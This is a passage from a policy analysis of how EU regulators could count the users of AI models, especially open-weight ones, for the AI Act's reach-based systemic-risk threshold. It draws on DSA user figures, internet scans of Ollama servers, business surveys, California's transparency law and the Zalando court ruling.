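The only official EU figure is one that the Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to publish. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives ChatGPT's search features an average of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 30 September 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the Commission had already designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August because its reported user numbers were above the law's threshold of 45 million.

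This is good evidence that a large company can count its EU users when the law requires it. But the figure is for a service, so it doesn't show how many people used each of the models behind ChatGPT, and it leaves out everyone who uses an OpenAI model through another company's app. The reporting scheme in the Joint Research Centre study would provide both missing counts, at least for apps above the reporting threshold.

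### Scans for self-hosted models

Businesses that run an open-weight model on their own machines do not appear in any host's records. Researchers can find some of them by scanning the internet for servers that respond to anyone. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned almost every day for a year for servers with Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. They collected only each server's software version and list of installed models.

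They found 16,059 reachable servers on the last day, in February 2026, and 152,137 different addresses over the year. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day. Some servers may have appeared under more than one address, so the yearly total could be well above the number of servers. Neither figure measures how many businesses or people use the servers, since a server might have thousands of users or none.

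The lists of models help a little with the Llama puzzle. Four versions of Llama were among the ten most common models and together made up about 11% of all listings in a year when Meta dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten, so plenty of people evidently still had Llama installed. But the most common model was SmolLM2 135M, which is so small that many of its installations may be tests. The average server listed about four models, and a listing doesn't show that anyone used the model.

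Scans also miss most of what a regulator would want to count. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, so a scan won't find an ordinary laptop installation. It also won't find a server behind a firewall or a login, which is how a careful business would set one up. Other programs for running models need separate scans. Xu and colleagues found servers in 157 countries and regions, with Germany and France together accounting for about 16% of daily sightings, but a server in Germany may serve users anywhere. A scan can show that people are running a particular model themselves, and roughly when they started, but it can't support an estimate of how many there are.

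### Could a survey of businesses do better?

Official surveys reach businesses that hosts and scans can't detect. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies every year whether they use AI and for what purposes. It doesn't ask which model they use, and most couldn't say. The 400 hotels that pay for the Lyon company's app, for example, know that it translates but have no reason to know which model it runs on.

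But Röttger and colleagues' objection to surveys is weaker for app operators than for the public. The Lyon company must know which model it uses, because its engineers chose it and its software has to load it or call it by name. A survey of companies that build AI into their products could therefore ask about specific models, including those they run themselves.

The survey would need a large sample. If it drew on 2 million companies and 10,000 of them used a given model, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about ten users. That result could plausibly correspond to a true number anywhere from about 5,000 to 18,000, so the survey couldn't show whether the model had reached the 10,000 in point (f). A sample of 50,000 would narrow the range to between roughly 9,000 and 11,000, but would cost far more.

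## Whether a reach test favours or burdens open releases

No download log, host's record or survey covers every user of an open-weight model, so a regulator applying a reach test has to decide how to treat the users these sources miss. If it leaves them out, an open-weight model can stay below a threshold that an equally popular closed model exceeds. If it estimates their number and counts them, the developer may take on duties because of users served by companies it has never dealt with.

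### How an open model can stay below the threshold

Suppose 12,000 EU businesses use a closed model and another 12,000 use an open-weight one. The closed model's developer sells access only through its own API, so all 12,000 appear in its accounts and the model meets the threshold for the presumption in point (f). The open-weight model's developer has 1,000 API customers, and the other 11,000 businesses use the model through hosts or run it themselves. If the Commission counted only developers' accounts, the open-weight model would be 9,000 short of the 10,000 threshold.

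This advantage depends more on who runs the model than on whether its weights are public. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, compared access to two open-weight models. DeepSeek offered its own API for DeepSeek v3, while only other companies offered APIs for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek could therefore reach 10,000 business users through accounts on its own API, while Meta would have none for an equally open model.

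The advantage is also smaller than the example suggests, because the compute test does not depend on the number of users. A low user count mainly helps models below the compute threshold, which could otherwise be designated mainly because of their reach.

One could reply that missing these users does no harm, because user numbers are a poor measure of risk. Google argued in its October 2023 paper that a model with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in critical sectors, that people with bad intentions will look for a suitable model whether or not it is popular, and that millions of people may use a model for trivial tasks. It wanted regulators to test models' capabilities instead of counting users. Google was writing about models in general, but its complaint that third parties deploy the same model in many applications applies most strongly to open weights.

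Google's examples show that a model with few users isn't necessarily safe, but they don't rule out user count as a factor in risk. Google accepted that harm from known risks might become more likely as a model spreads. If 12,000 businesses rely on a model that writes insecure code, they all have the same weakness, even if each uses it for something minor.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a comment on the first draft of the Code of Practice, gives this view some support from the open-release side. Hugging Face expected systemic harm to come mainly from unintentional harm caused by poor commercial deployment "at unprecedented scales". It wasn't discussing a user threshold, and it criticised rules based only on the model and not its context. Its argument is a reason to care about reach, but also to put more of the duties on the companies that deploy models.

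### What an open developer cannot control

A closed developer with 9,900 business customers can see that it is approaching the threshold and could stop accepting new ones. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company that runs an API can identify its users, limit their requests and block them at any time. An open developer can do none of this for copies that other people run, even if it takes the weights down.

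A developer can also estimate its training computation before release and decide whether to publish the weights knowing which duties will follow. It can't do this with reach because, as Google pointed out, user numbers vary and nobody knows them until after deployment. A small lab might publish a model in 2027 and move on to other work before another company builds it into a popular office program in 2029. If the Commission then designated the model, the lab would have to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents involving copies it had never known about.

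The Act offers some protection against this, since a high user count has no effect unless the Commission decides to designate the model. Article 52 also lets a developer ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if the developer has new reasons.

This answers the worry about being caught unawares, but some of the duties would still be hard to carry out. The lab could test its old model and publish a warning, but it couldn't make anyone install a safer version. Developers of open-weight models above the compute threshold face the same difficulty, but they know about it before release. The extra burden of a reach test is therefore mostly the lack of advance notice. The Commission could reduce this burden by asking a developer designated for reach to do only what is still possible for the released weights, and applying the full duties to its next version.

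### How much the open-source exemption is worth

A designated model also loses the Act's exemption for open-source models. According to the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working draft from 2025, developers of qualifying models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, and Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* describes the same limit after the Commission's final guidelines.

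Losing the exemption therefore means preparing two sets of documents and, for some developers, appointing a representative. This is a small burden for Alibaba but could be a serious one for a volunteer project. Some of the documentation would already exist, because developers must publish information about the model's architecture and use to qualify for the exemption. The risk assessments and security measures that come with systemic-risk status are likely to cost far more, and they apply to closed developers too.

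Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. Under the AI Office's draft, the licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment, and may set only a few conditions, such as crediting the developer. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission, says that the MIT and Apache licences meet the Act's definition and that Llama 4's does not. If that is right, Llama 4 did not qualify for the exemption, so Meta could not have lost it.

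The licence conditions also make counting harder. To learn its reach, a developer could require every host and app operator that uses the model to report user numbers. But that condition concerns neither crediting the developer nor keeping the distribution terms the same, so under the draft the developer would probably lose the exemption.

### What industry and open-source groups asked for

Several groups wanted to avoid thresholds altogether. In October 2023, the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, objected to using specific metrics. Their detailed criticism was about computation, and they did not discuss how to count an open model's users. They proposed basic documentation and internal safety testing for every model. Developers that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have had no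 further duties, while closed developers would have faced outside testing and regular audits.

Under that plan, nobody would have needed to count users. But the same duties would have applied to the release of an open model whether half of Europe's companies relied on it or nobody used it. Publishing a model lets outsiders find its faults, which is valuable, but somebody still has to look for them and tell the companies affected.

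DigitalEurope's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by 33 industry representatives, said that the concept of a "high-impact" model "cannot be measured". The statement objected to classifying any model by its impact and did not mention open weights.

Open-source groups mostly asked for lighter duties and did not discuss reach. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, six organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub and Open Future, asked for proportional requirements that treat open-source development separately. Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) made a similar request but also opposed any loophole that would let original developers give up responsibility for their models. Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) again called for proportionate treatment, also without discussing user numbers.

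Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models summarised other positions in late 2023. They listed Mistral AI as a critic of the Act's compliance burden, and Open Future and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, as supporters of requirements for foundation models. They didn't report what any of the three thought about counting users, so it would be a mistake to cite these organisations for or against a reach test.

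### Who could do the counting

The Stanford researchers favoured a tier based on demonstrated impact. They suggested seven measures, including paying customers, applications built on the model, total users of those applications and the number of queries. They thought every developer should know its number of paying customers, but accepted that some of the others are harder to track for open models.

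Their solution was to have everyone who builds an application declare which models it depends on. They compared these declarations to citations. Scientists can't see who reads their papers, but they can see who cites them because Google Scholar collects the citations. If applications declared their models, a developer could publish its weights and leave the counting to others.

The comparison works fairly well for public products but less well for a company's internal tools, because nobody outside the company can check whether it has declared them. A declaration also shows only that an application uses the model, so the authority would need the application's user counts to work out how many people the model reaches.

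App operators are well placed to supply those counts, and some licences already rely on them to know their own user numbers. Meta's licence for Llama and Moonshot AI's licence for its Kimi models both set monthly-user limits for companies that use the models in their products. Each company has to work out whether it has passed the limit, so the developer doesn't have to count users. But the limit applies to each company separately, so a model with many users spread across a thousand small apps could have wide reach without any company passing it.

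Hosts could fill part of this gap, which is why the Joint Research Centre study's reporting scheme includes them. Model-sharing platforms such as Hugging Face are less useful, because they cannot track a model after someone downloads it. The AI Office's draft also treats the company that uploads a model as its provider, not the platform that stores it.

It would probably be best for hosts to report how many business customers use each model, for large app operators to report how many end users they have, and for developers to report only their own customer numbers. Hosts and app operators would have to do some work for a classification that affects someone else, but only they have the records.

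### California's short-lived user threshold

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) used a threshold of this kind for a different purpose. It applied to anyone who produced a generative AI system that had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and was accessible in the state. These producers had to put hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for detecting such content. The law did not define a user, specify whether users outside California counted, or specify how to treat people who used a licensed copy from another company.

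The law took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, that removed the threshold immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. Companies had only eight weeks to try counting users, so the amendment is not evidence that counting had failed.

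The change removes any advantage for developers whose users are hard to count, but it also brings in small open developers that the threshold had protected. SB 1000 limits developers' duties over other people's copies. A developer who knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The developer does not have to monitor licensees or investigate what they do. This suits open weights fairly well, because the duty depends on what the developer knows rather than how many users it has.

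A 2025 amendment sets a similar rule for model-sharing platforms, starting on 1 January 2027. A site that offers model weights or source code for download must not knowingly provide a system that doesn't add the required labels. This rule also applies regardless of the number of users.

The EU couldn't easily copy this approach. California can apply its rules to everyone because adding a label is fairly cheap, but extending the AI Act's systemic-risk duties to every general-purpose model would be far more expensive. The EU therefore needs some way of choosing which models the duties cover, whether or not it uses reach.

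### When users cannot be separated

An EU court has ruled on what the Commission may do when a company can't say which of its users count towards a legal threshold. The case concerned Zalando, an online fashion shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers. Under the Digital Services Act, Zalando was an online platform only because of the part of its business that served other sellers, and the Commission could designate it as a very large one if that part had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

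*The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reports that more than 83 million people used Zalando's site each month. Zalando argued that about 30 million should count, based on the value of other sellers' sales. But it couldn't identify which visitors had seen those sellers' information, partly because a product sold by both Zalando and another seller had a single page. The General Court ruled that the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen the information.

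The default determined the outcome, since 30 million is below the threshold and 83 million is well above it. Zalando said it would appeal and complained that the method for counting users was still uncertain, according to MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025).

A default could be just as decisive for an AI model. Suppose an open-weight model has 6,000 EU business customers on its developer's API. A separate host that also offers the model has 12,000 EU business customers but doesn't record which models they use. If the Commission leaves out the host's customers, it counts 6,000 business users and the presumption in point (f) doesn't apply. If it includes them all, it counts at least 12,000 and the presumption applies.

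The ruling fits closed developers better than open ones. If a company runs several models behind one chatbot and can't tell which users each model served, the Commission could argue by analogy that every user counts for every model. The company knows its total number of users, controls the service and could start keeping better records.

For an open-weight model, the same default would give the developer extra duties because a host lacked adequate records. Zalando could have redesigned its own pages, but a developer can't make an unrelated host improve its logs. The default would therefore put little pressure on the host to fix the problem.

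The analogy is weaker still for businesses that run the weights themselves. Zalando's 83 million was a known total that included everyone who might count. There is no such total for self-hosted models, so the Commission would have to invent one, perhaps by treating every business in the EU as a user. The two laws also differ in whom they count, since the Digital Services Act includes people who merely see information on a platform, while point (f) refers to registered business users.

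A fairer default would base the count on records. The Commission could count all of a host's customers only when the developer owns the host, and require other hosts to separate their customers by model. It would also need evidence, such as a survey of app operators, before adding businesses that run the model on their own machines.
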